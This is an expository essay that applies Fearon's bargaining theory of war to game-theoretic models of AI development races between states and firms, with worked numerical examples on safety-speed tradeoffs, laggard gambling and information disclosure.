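# The Bargaining Theory of War in Formal Models of the AI Race

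## How bargaining theory explains war

The bargaining theory of war, developed in political science and economics, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, such as a stretch of territory, and can either divide it by agreement or fight over it. Fighting destroys value, so some agreement should leave both better off than war would. Bargaining theorists try to explain why states sometimes fight anyway. The theory's modern form owes much to political scientist James Fearon's article *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

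Researchers who study artificial intelligence have built a different kind of model, the race model, in which rivals compete to be first with a technology and choose how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) described an early version in which several teams each want to build the first powerful AI and may skimp on precautions to do so. The racer with more capability is the leader and the racer with less is the laggard. In the early models, a team can do nothing to its rivals except beat them. But a government that expects to lose could also sabotage the rival's programme, which means damaging it without starting an open war, or bomb its data centres. Explaining how a race changes when the laggard can attack requires both kinds of model and some shared vocabulary.

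### Games, payoffs and equilibria

Game theory studies situations in which one party's best choice depends on what others will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, another sometimes has falling rocks, and the third has cobras. A traveller with no enemies takes the safe bridge. A fugitive with an armed pursuer waiting on the far bank has a harder choice, because the safe bridge is the obvious place for the pursuer to wait, and the pursuer knows that the fugitive knows this.

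In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player from every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, including any costs. When the outcome is uncertain, the payoff is an average, so a 60 per cent chance of a prize worth 1 counts as 0.6. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

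An invented example shows how an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Racers A and B each choose to be careful or to hurry. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A hurries** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by hurrying and 2 by taking care. If B hurries, A gets 1 by hurrying and 0 by taking care. So A does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both hurry and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by taking care. A promise to be careful would not help unless it could be enforced, since each would gain by breaking it.

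### The puzzle of costly war

Fearon began from the fact that wars are costly yet keep happening. This may be because leaders are irrational, or because they enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon thought both explanations mattered a good deal in practice, but he set them aside to ask the narrower question of whether two states can go to war when each acts as a single rational player that counts the full cost.

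Many scholars had thought it obvious that rational states could go to war. Some pointed to anarchy, meaning that no world government exists to stop states from using force. Others said that a war happens when each side expects to gain more than it loses. Fearon objected that neither argument explains why the two sides don't settle without fighting. Suppose a war ends with A holding two thirds of a province. Both sides would have done better to agree on that border beforehand and avoid the deaths and expense. They know in advance that fighting will bring such losses, so to explain the war we have to identify what stopped them from making the deal.

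### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1. Let A's share be x, so B's share is 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B wins everything. Fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, whoever wins. These losses are the conflict costs.

A's payoff from war is then p − a, and A accepts any share larger than that. B's payoff from war is 1 − p − b, and B accepts a division if its own share, 1 − x, is larger than that, which means x is smaller than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − a and p + b to war. This interval, called the bargaining range, has width a + b, so it exists whenever war costs anything.

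If p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. These add up to 0.8 because fighting destroys 0.2. The bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.5 to 0.7. A division that gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 leaves each of them 0.1 better off than war would. Fearon illustrated the same point with money. Two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. The gamble is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them at least $31.

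A change in military strength moves the range without changing its width. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9. A would get more and B less, but they would have just as much room for a deal. In this theory, then, an imbalance of power does not by itself cause war.

Where the parties settle inside the range depends on how they bargain. Suppose A can make one demand, which B must accept or fight over. With p = 0.6 and both sides fully informed, A demands 0.7 and B accepts, keeping the 0.3 that war would have been worth to it. The outcome is peaceful, but A gets the whole 0.2 saved by avoiding war. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the field, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) describe this as the general result for ultimatums under full information, with the responding side getting the smallest share it would accept rather than fight.

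The costs a and b measure the damage of war relative to the value of the prize. If the prize doubles in value and the war does the same damage, each cost falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the range narrows to between 0.55 and 0.65. A more valuable prize therefore shrinks the range of possible settlements but never eliminates it. This matters for AI because race models usually assume that being first is enormously valuable.

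Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. First, there is one true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side is so fond of gambling that it would prefer an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. Fearon thought few leaders had ever been that fond of gambling, with Hitler as a possible exception. Third, the stake can be divided so that some feasible split falls inside the bargaining range.

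### Why the parties miss the deal

If there is always a range of deals that both sides prefer to war, something must keep states that fight from finding one or trusting it. Fearon thought the main obstacles were private information and commitment problems. He considered indivisible stakes a possible explanation in principle, but a weaker one.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or aims and the other does not. Secrecy alone does not explain war, because both sides could gain by sharing what they know. But each also wants a good deal, and a state that looks stronger or more willing to fight will get a better one. Weak states therefore have reason to talk like strong ones, so what states say stops being informative. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning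 had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state has to do something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising its army, and such steps can themselves bring war closer. A state may also be unable to prove its strength without revealing a war plan, which may ruin the plan.

A commitment problem arises when both sides would prefer a settlement to war, but one of them will later have reason to break it and no authority can enforce it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise to leave him alone. In many games, repeated dealings make promises credible because a cheat can expect to be punished later. They do not help the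 gunslingers, because a victim killed in the first betrayal cannot punish the killer.

What two states are bargaining over can also itself be a source of power. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some small islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected Stalin to use the stronger position to press for more, and the two countries fought the Winter War. Fearon suggests that, although the islands were a minor concession, Stalin could not credibly promise to stop there.

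Indivisible stakes are prizes that no one can split, so no division falls inside the bargaining range. Fearon's example is a throne, which only one prince can occupy. But states can usually compensate the loser with money or with concessions on another issue. They can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done with construction contracts. Fearon suspected that when such solutions fail, the cause is more often domestic politics than the nature of the prize.

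Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate explanation. Suppose A and B are fighting over something that only one can have, with p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each as before. They could instead hold a lottery that gives A the prize with probability 0.6. The lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from war, because it has the same odds without the destruction. But the loser may refuse to accept the result and fight anyway. Powell compared this with arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. The same reasoning applies to states that like to gamble, since they too would do better with the lottery than with war.

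Powell's argument seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it has a direct bearing on races.

The racers could agree to share the winner's gains, even though only one of them can come first. The main difficulty is that the winner might not keep the agreement after winning.

Bargaining models can show what makes an attack more or less attractive, but they cannot predict whether or when a particular war will start. Fearon conceded that secrecy and the lack of a world government are always present, while war is not, so an explanation of war must rely on factors that vary, such as the size of a shift in power or the cost of fighting. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) goes further, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis ended in war and another did not is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

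### Preemption and preventive attack

Baliga and Sjöström distinguish two commitment problems that are easy to confuse because both end with one side attacking first. A side attacks preemptively when it fears that its rival is about to attack, and preventively when it wants to stop its rival from becoming stronger later.

Preemption makes sense only if striking first improves the odds. Suppose the costs are still 0.1 each, and A wins with probability 0.65 if it strikes first and 0.55 if B does. A can get 0.55 from a surprise attack (0.65 less the cost), so it needs at least that much from a peaceful deal. By the same reasoning, B will leave A no more than 0.65. The range of deals that will hold shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1. If the two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, the range shrinks to the single point 0.6, and with any larger advantage it vanishes. Many divisions would still be better for both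 sides than war, but under any of them at least one side would do better by attacking without warning. Fearon doubted that this extreme case was common, since the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought a smaller first-strike advantage was more likely to make other causes of war worse by leaving less room for a deal.

A preventive attack can occur without a first-strike advantage or any sign that the rival is planning anything. Suppose everyone expects A's chance of winning to rise from 0.6 to 0.8. The bargaining range will then move from 0.5–0.7 to 0.7–0.9, and the most B can get will fall from 0.5 to 0.3. A may promise not to press its advantage, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger. As Fearon put it, B fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it does not expect A ever to attack. By attacking now, B would fight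 at its current odds, and whether that justifies a war depends on how large the shift will be.

Both fears were present in 1914. German leaders had a preventive motive because they had watched Russian military power grow and worried about what Russia could later demand. By late July and August, governments also feared that waiting would let an enemy strike first. Fearon thought that this second fear came late in the crisis, and that the preventive motive made Berlin more willing to risk war but was not enough to cause it.

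A laggard that attacked a leader's AI programme to keep it from winning the race would be making a preventive attack. The leader might have no hostile plans; the laggard could attack simply because the leader could dictate terms after winning. Some papers on AI use "preemption" to mean deploying a system before a rival does, which is a way of racing that involves no attack. Preventive and preemptive attacks might also be averted in different ways. Forces that can survive a surprise attack reduce the temptation to preempt, but they do little for a state that expects to be much weaker in five years. In that case, Fearon noted, the rising state can give away or limit some of its new strength, and may have good reason to if that spares it an attack while it is still weak.

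## Race models in which no one can attack

In the earliest formal model of an AI race, a team that has fallen behind can improve its chances only by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues circulated the model in 2013 and published it in *AI & Society* in 2016. Each team has a capability x, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.

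The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 0, the teams do not care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider teams that would rather have a disaster than see a rival succeed.

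### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose two teams know their own and each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Its AI then works with probability just under s − d, which is roughly the laggard's payoff. If the laggard lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s and the laggard's payoff is s(1 − e). The laggard therefore does better by undercutting when s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

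The leader can take precautions only up to d/e, its lead divided by the enmity. If it takes more, the laggard will undercut it and win. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.4 and get a payoff of almost 0.4, whereas letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3. When the leader chooses 0.4, the laggard gets 0.2 either way, so it has no reason to undercut.

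In other equilibria the leader is even less safe, because the laggard sets its safety so low that the leader has to lower its own too. But in those equilibria the laggard would rather lose than win at the safety level it has chosen, so it makes sense to take d/e as the solution, as Armstrong and colleagues do.

A smaller lead makes the race more dangerous. If the lead falls to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Lower enmity makes the race safer. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

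The race also leaves both teams worse off than they could be, much as war does in Fearon's theory. In the example, the leader gets 0.4 and the laggard 0.2. If the laggard stood aside while the leader took every precaution, the leader would get 1 and the laggard 0.5. But once the leader has slowed down that much, the laggard can win with a safety level just under 0.8 and get almost 0.8, so the leader has little reason to trust the laggard's promise to stand aside unless someone can enforce it.

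The smallest difference in score settles this race, so its decisiveness, the degree to which a small lead raises the chance of winning, is at its maximum. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a less decisive rule. A frontrunner country and a laggard country each choose between racing and a moratorium, and the chance of winning rises smoothly with the lead, at a rate that depends on how uncertain the technology is. If the lead and the uncertainty are both 0.2, the laggard has a 27 per cent chance of winning when both countries hold back. If it alone races, cutting its safety from 1 to 0.85, its chance rises to 44 per cent. Cutting safety therefore improves a country's odds but no longer guarantees victory. The paper's thesis is that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium.

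Armstrong and colleagues also varied how much the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average chance of disaster is 42 per cent if both teams know both capabilities, and 56 per cent if each knows only its own. If neither team knows even its own capability, both take every precaution and the chance is zero. Each team is then as likely to win as its rival, and the benefit of improving its chance of winning through a small cut in safety is cancelled by the added risk of disaster if it wins.

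More information can raise the risk of disaster, a finding that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later re-examined for states. Extra competitors usually raise it too. With an enmity of 1 and no information, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

### States that can wait

In Armstrong's model, each team makes one choice and the race is over. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time between two states. Each wants to be first to use a technology that would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 moves up a level with a fixed probability, so a state that is behind may catch up.

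In every period, each state chooses whether to wait or deploy. A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 1 has only one version, which it barely understands. A deployment may win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing, in which case the race goes on. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk. This gives a state at a lower level a reason to wait, but its rival may win first.

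The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 in a disaster. Enmity e is always less than 1 in this model, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster. If both deploy in the same period, the state with the more powerful version goes first, and its rival gets a turn only if nothing happens. If the versions are equally powerful, a coin toss decides the order.

The next table gives the odds for a single attempt, using the numbers from one of the paper's examples and an assumed 16 per cent chance that a state's most powerful version causes a disaster.

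| Who deploys what | Disaster | Victory | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, most powerful version | 16% | 79% | 5% |
| Level 2, weaker version | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Level 1, its only version | 16% | 34% | 50% |

Stafford and colleagues looked for equilibria in which each state's actions depend only on the two knowledge levels. Where they found several, they reported the one with the lowest chance of disaster. Their results therefore describe rivals who settle on the least dangerous of these equilibria, and real rivals might do worse.

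### Why safer technology can raise the risk

In this model, the race can become more dangerous when the most powerful version of the technology becomes safer, because states that were holding back decide that it is now safe enough to use. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

The table below covers a race that begins with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1, with an enmity of 0.3. The states' behaviour changes at two values of the most powerful version's chance of causing a disaster, roughly 17 per cent and 20 per cent. The table's last column gives the chance that the whole race ends in disaster, calculated from the paper's settings, which include a 25 per cent chance of moving up a level in each period.

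| Danger of the most powerful version | What the states do | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. | 4% |
| 19% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful version. | 10% |
| 16% | Both deploy the most powerful version they have. | 17% |

Cutting the danger of the most powerful version from 25 to 16 per cent would more than quadruple the total risk. Even cutting it to 5 per cent, the lowest value these settings allow, would leave the total a little over 5 per cent, still higher than when the technology was so dangerous that nobody wanted to use it.

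Between the first two rows, the leader stops waiting and deploys its weaker version. That version is just as dangerous as before, but a tie with the laggard has become more dangerous. At 25 per cent, tied states would both use the weaker version, so the leader can risk a tie while it tries to reach level 3. At 19 per cent, tied states would use the most powerful version, so the leader tries to win before the laggard catches up. In the last row, the laggard also deploys, and the leader responds with its most powerful version to go first.

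Stafford and colleagues proved that this reversal can happen when the states are tied, and found by computation that it also happens when one is ahead. It is less likely when enmity is high, because bitter rivals will already be using their most powerful versions, so making those safer simply reduces the risk. Greater enmity itself did not lower the total risk in any case they examined.

Their practical example is fully autonomous weapons. Major powers have held back from fielding them for fear of horrific mistakes, but a modest improvement in reliability might persuade them to field the weapons while they were still dangerous. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results would cut the danger substantially, or first work on making a less powerful version safe so that states choose it instead.

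The reversal depends on research that makes only the most dangerous version safer, and on states that were holding back because of the danger, so I don't take it as a general argument against safety research.

### The frustrated laggard

In Armstrong's model, close races are more dangerous. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a tie, because the laggard may gamble. If the laggard waits, it will probably lose and get −e, where e is the level of enmity. It could instead deploy a version of the AI that it barely understands. Compared with losing, victory would improve its payoff by e and a disaster would worsen it by 1 − e. When enmity is high, losing is already nearly as bad as a disaster, so the laggard risks little by deploying.

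Suppose an attempt by the laggard has a 3 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With an enmity of 0.9, the expected gain from winning is 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027 and the expected loss from disaster is 0.11 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.011. The laggard therefore gambles, even though it is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. With an enmity of 0.5, the expected gain is 0.015 and the expected loss is 0.055, so it waits.

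The attempt settles the race, by victory or disaster, 14 per cent of the time. Stafford and colleagues call this figure low-tech performance, since it measures what a state can do with the less capable technology. If waiting means near-certain defeat, the laggard gambles when enmity multiplied by low-tech performance exceeds the danger of the attempt, here 11 per cent. It therefore gambles at an enmity of 0.9, where the product is 12.6 per cent, but not at 0.5, where it is 7 per cent.

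Two tied states face a similar calculation. A tied state that waits has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is e/2. It will deploy the weaker version if the chance of settling the race, multiplied by e/2, exceeds the chance that this version causes a disaster. If the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent, tied states deploy the weaker version when enmity times low-tech performance is above 0.02.

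Proposition 2 of the paper combines these calculations into three cases, which depend on the product of enmity and low-tech performance. If the product is at most twice the danger of the weaker version, everyone waits for level 3 and there is no risk. If it is somewhat higher, the laggard still waits but tied states deploy, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. Above a further threshold, the laggard gambles and the gap becomes more dangerous. The proof requires the weaker version to be fairly safe, the most powerful version to be neither very safe nor very dangerous, and knowledge to grow either slowly or quickly enough.

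The table gives the chance that a race ends in disaster at four levels of enmity. As in the paper's settings for this result, states learn slowly and low-tech performance is fixed at 14 per cent.

| Enmity | What the states do when one is behind | Total risk with a laggard | Total risk in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Both wait | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | Both wait | 3% | 7% |
| 0.5 | The leader deploys its weaker version and the laggard waits | 7% | 7% |
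| 0.9 | The leader deploys its weaker version and the laggard gambles | 41% | 7% |

The 41 per cent is much higher than the danger of any single attempt because most attempts achieve nothing and the laggard keeps trying. If the laggard caught up, it would switch to an equally powerful version with a 1 per cent chance of disaster instead of 11. Even the leader does slightly better in a tie than ahead of such a laggard, which is one reason a leader might agree to share knowledge.

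A laggard is dangerous in this way only if it is capable as well as hostile. If its technology has almost no chance of winning, it waits, however much it fears losing. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race. Runners who are level avoid cheating in case they are caught, and those far behind give up, but those slightly behind may cut a corner because they cannot win otherwise.

Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern with three racers, and when even the highest knowledge level carries some risk. They also found it when a disaster hurts only the state that caused it. That change removes one of the leader's motives, which is to win quickly before the laggard causes a disaster for everyone. They describe winning quickly for this reason as preempting the rival, but they mean deploying first, not attacking.

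There is a little experimental evidence about how people behave when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants raced in pairs. In each round a participant could play Safe and advance one step, or play Unsafe and advance one and a half. Playing Unsafe also gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one in five chance of being the last.

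The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants were no more careful when the risk could reach 90 per cent than when it could reach 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that participants played Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and also when they were behind.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, the link between being behind and playing Unsafe was statistically significant when the researchers controlled for each participant's first move (p = 0.048), but not without that control (p = 0.113). The link also applied only when both players had just played Safe. Among participants who had just played Unsafe, being behind did not make another Unsafe choice more likely. The results fit the idea that people gamble when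 they are losing, but they do not show whether people who are hopelessly behind give up, as the model predicts.

### What the laggard cannot do

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* a state can use its technology aggressively, for example by building a cyberweapon and attacking its rival's financial institutions. But such an attack either wins the race, causes a disaster or achieves nothing, so it cannot set the rival back. After a failed attempt, the leader still has all its knowledge and is as likely as before to reach the next level.

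A preventive attack is meant to set a rival back, which no one can do in this model. Stafford and colleagues remark in a footnote that the pressure to deploy early when there is a frustrated laggard resembles the incentive for preventive attack. In both cases a state acts now because it expects its position to get worse. But their laggard can only wait to lose or use a technology it does not understand. If it could instead wreck the leader's laboratories, it might prefer that to an 11 per cent chance of a disaster that would hurt it too. A leader that expected an attack might also race differently.

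The states cannot bargain either. The loser always gets −e, and the winner cannot offer it a share of the gains in return for staying out of the race. There is therefore no bargaining range, and the costs of conflict, which create that range in bargaining theory, play no role.

Stafford and colleagues consider what other countries might do about a frustrated laggard. They could help it catch up, so that it could compete without being reckless, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading too much into this and think it may be better to reduce enmity, or to dissuade both sides from deploying an especially risky technology. If the laggard could attack, helping the leader pull away would have a drawback, because it would increase the shift in power that the laggard fears.

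### The firm models of 2026

Several economists and political scientists published new race models in 2026, most of them about competing companies. The companies in these models can adjust their speed in more ways than Armstrong's teams could, but they still cannot attack.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though building the technology has become a bad bet. Dziuda told UChicago News that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe,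 so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of the effect. In the model, three laboratories are moving from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 per cent. If only one laboratory slowed down, the gain would be much smaller. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, adjusting the strength of competition to fit them. The results therefore show how much a common rule could matter if that scenario were right.

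In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study when rivals would slow down without a rule requiring it. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. As long as either firm is advancing, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there can count on its rival to stop too. That point may still be well beyond where a monopolist would stop. With one set of values from the paper, a monopolist stops after about 1.9 units of time, while competing firms may go on until about 3.5.

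Both firms may race until disaster if news of a stop travels slowly. Doubts about the rival are worse, because every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks it sufficiently likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. This is consistent with Armstrong's result that information is dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn how close their rivals are, which can tempt them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped, which makes it safer to stop as well.

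In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of it. The firms can avoid all risk by keeping pace with safety research. Whether they do depends on how the risk of getting ahead compares with the profit from going faster.

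Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. Each firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. If both race instead of keeping pace, their profits grow faster by (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5. If the risk of disaster is below 0.5 per unit of time, racing is worth it even when both do it, and they will not keep pace for long. A firm whose rival is racing anyway has more to gain from racing itself, namely 2 × 0.5 = 1, since slowing down would not spare it the damage from its rival's progress. Above a risk of 1, racing flat out is therefore no longer an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off keeping pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. (The paper's general result also covers risks that grow as the firms get further ahead.)

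Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest systems. A firm that secretly races for a year can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who can report on what firms are developing internally.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* cites proposals to keep the United States and China from racing by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres, but the firms in its own model cannot make such threats. That is a reasonable simplification for companies, which can't lawfully attack one another. But Fudenberg and Koh suggest in both papers that their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China, where the simplification matters more. In their models, a rival can punish a racer only by racing too, which increases the danger to both.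 A government could instead try to stop the racer by attacking. Whether that would make restraint more likely depends on how much the attacker would lose and how far the attack would set the racer back, and the models include neither.

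## Private information about capability

In bargaining theory, a state that is unsure of its rival's strength may offer too little and end up in a war that better information would have prevented. Race models also include rivals who do not know each other's strength, but these rivals make no offers. A racer that is unsure of its position may take too few precautions, yet better information can make the race more dangerous.

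### An offer to a rival of unknown strength

Suppose state A offers state B a share of something worth 1, and B must accept the offer or fight. B is either strong, with a 0.6 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. B knows which, but A does not. War costs each side 0.1, so fighting is worth 0.5 to a strong B and 0.2 to a weak one, and each type accepts any offer worth at least that much.

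Only two offers make sense for A. Both types of B would accept 0.5, while only the weak type would accept 0.2. An offer between the two gives a weak B more than it needs, and a strong B would still fight.

| A's offer | If B is weak | If B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B accepts and A keeps 0.5 | B accepts and A keeps 0.5 |
| 0.2 | B accepts and A keeps 0.8 | B fights and A gets 0.3 |

If A makes the lower offer of 0.2, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.8. A strong B fights, which leaves A with 0.3, its 0.4 chance of winning less the cost of war. If B is weak with probability q, the lower offer is therefore worth 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) to A. This is more than the 0.5 A gets from the higher offer when q is above 0.4. If B is equally likely to be weak or strong, the lower offer is worth 0.55, so A offers 0.2, and war follows whenever B is strong.

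A rationally accepts a risk of war in exchange for a better deal if B is weak. If A knew B's type, it would offer 0.5 to a strong B and 0.2 to a weak one, and neither would fight. But A cannot rely on B's claim to be strong, since a weak B would make the same claim.

*Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models a government negotiating with a rival group, and separates whether any offer would guarantee peace from which offer the government would choose. In the paper's example, an offer of 0.5 guarantees peace, but the government prefers to gamble on a lower offer if it thinks the group is probably weak.

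A is more willing to make the risky offer when the costs of war are low or when the two types of B differ greatly in strength. If war cost each side 0.05, A would make the risky offer whenever q was above 0.25. If the costs were 0.1 again but B's chance of winning was either 0.7 or 0.2, the threshold would be 0.29. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports similar patterns from earlier research, in which a wider spread of possible strengths makes war more likely and peace is certain only if the combined cost of war is large enough.

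Secrecy can benefit a state even though it raises the risk of war. If A thinks B is probably strong, a weak B gets 0.5 instead of 0.2, so it has reason to keep inspectors out. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Andrew Kydd, who found that states with a reputation for weakness tend to arm in private to get better terms. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori found that states may prefer to hide their capabilities for the same reason, even when this makes war more likely.

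### From performance to a chance of winning

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system or a new biological weapon, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The model has no offers and no war. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it makes little sense to treat the race as bargaining over shares when the winner may gain so much power.

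The payoffs are the same as in Armstrong's model, so a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity. Each state's capability x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum μ, and its performance, k, is its capability less its safety, x − s. A state's expected payoff is therefore

(its chance of winning × its own safety) + (1 − e) × (its rival's chance of winning × the rival's safety).

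The main change is in how a state wins. In Armstrong's model the higher score always wins. Here, the first state's chance of winning is

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)],

where exp(z) means the number 2.718… raised to the power z. Only the gap between k₁ and k₂ matters. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 each state has an even chance whatever it does, and as m grows without limit the model turns into Armstrong's.

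| Lead in performance | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 62% | 73% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 92% | 99% | almost 100% |

Economists call a formula like this a contest success function. It converts what rivals put into a contest into each one's chance of winning. Researchers use them to model both wars and innovation races, so such a function could also supply the probability p in a bargaining model. In models of conflict, m represents the advantage of attacking over defending. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* uses a related function to give each firm a share of the profits instead of a chance of winning them.

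An older type of contest success function uses the ratio of the contestants' inputs. A contestant who puts in 2 against a rival's 1 wins two times in three, and one who puts in 11 against 10 wins 52 per cent of the time. In the logistic formula above, which uses differences, these two contestants would have the same odds because each leads by 1. An earlier draft of the paper, Emery, Park and Trager (2022), *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives two reasons for preferring differences. The ratio formula breaks down mathematically when performance can be zero, and the economist Jack Hirshleifer had argued from historical examples that it suits conflicts only under ideal conditions.

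One objection to the logistic formula is that it does not build in diminishing returns to effort. Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that this hardly matters when a state badly wants to win, citing the United States, which spent over 4 per cent of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966.

### Unknown, private and public capability

Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model for three cases. In the first, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. The researchers consider this extreme, since a real government would have some idea of its own progress. In the second, each state knows only its own capability, as when governments run secret programmes. In the third, both capabilities are public, perhaps because the states demonstrate them or because spying makes secrecy impossible.

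The effect of disclosure is easiest to see when the higher performance always wins. Suppose the enmity, e, is 0.9 and the leader's capability, x, is 1. If capabilities are private, the leader cannot tell how close its rival is, and its equilibrium safety is x/(1 + e), or 0.53. The chance of disaster is 47 per cent whether the rival's capability is 0.9 or 0.2.

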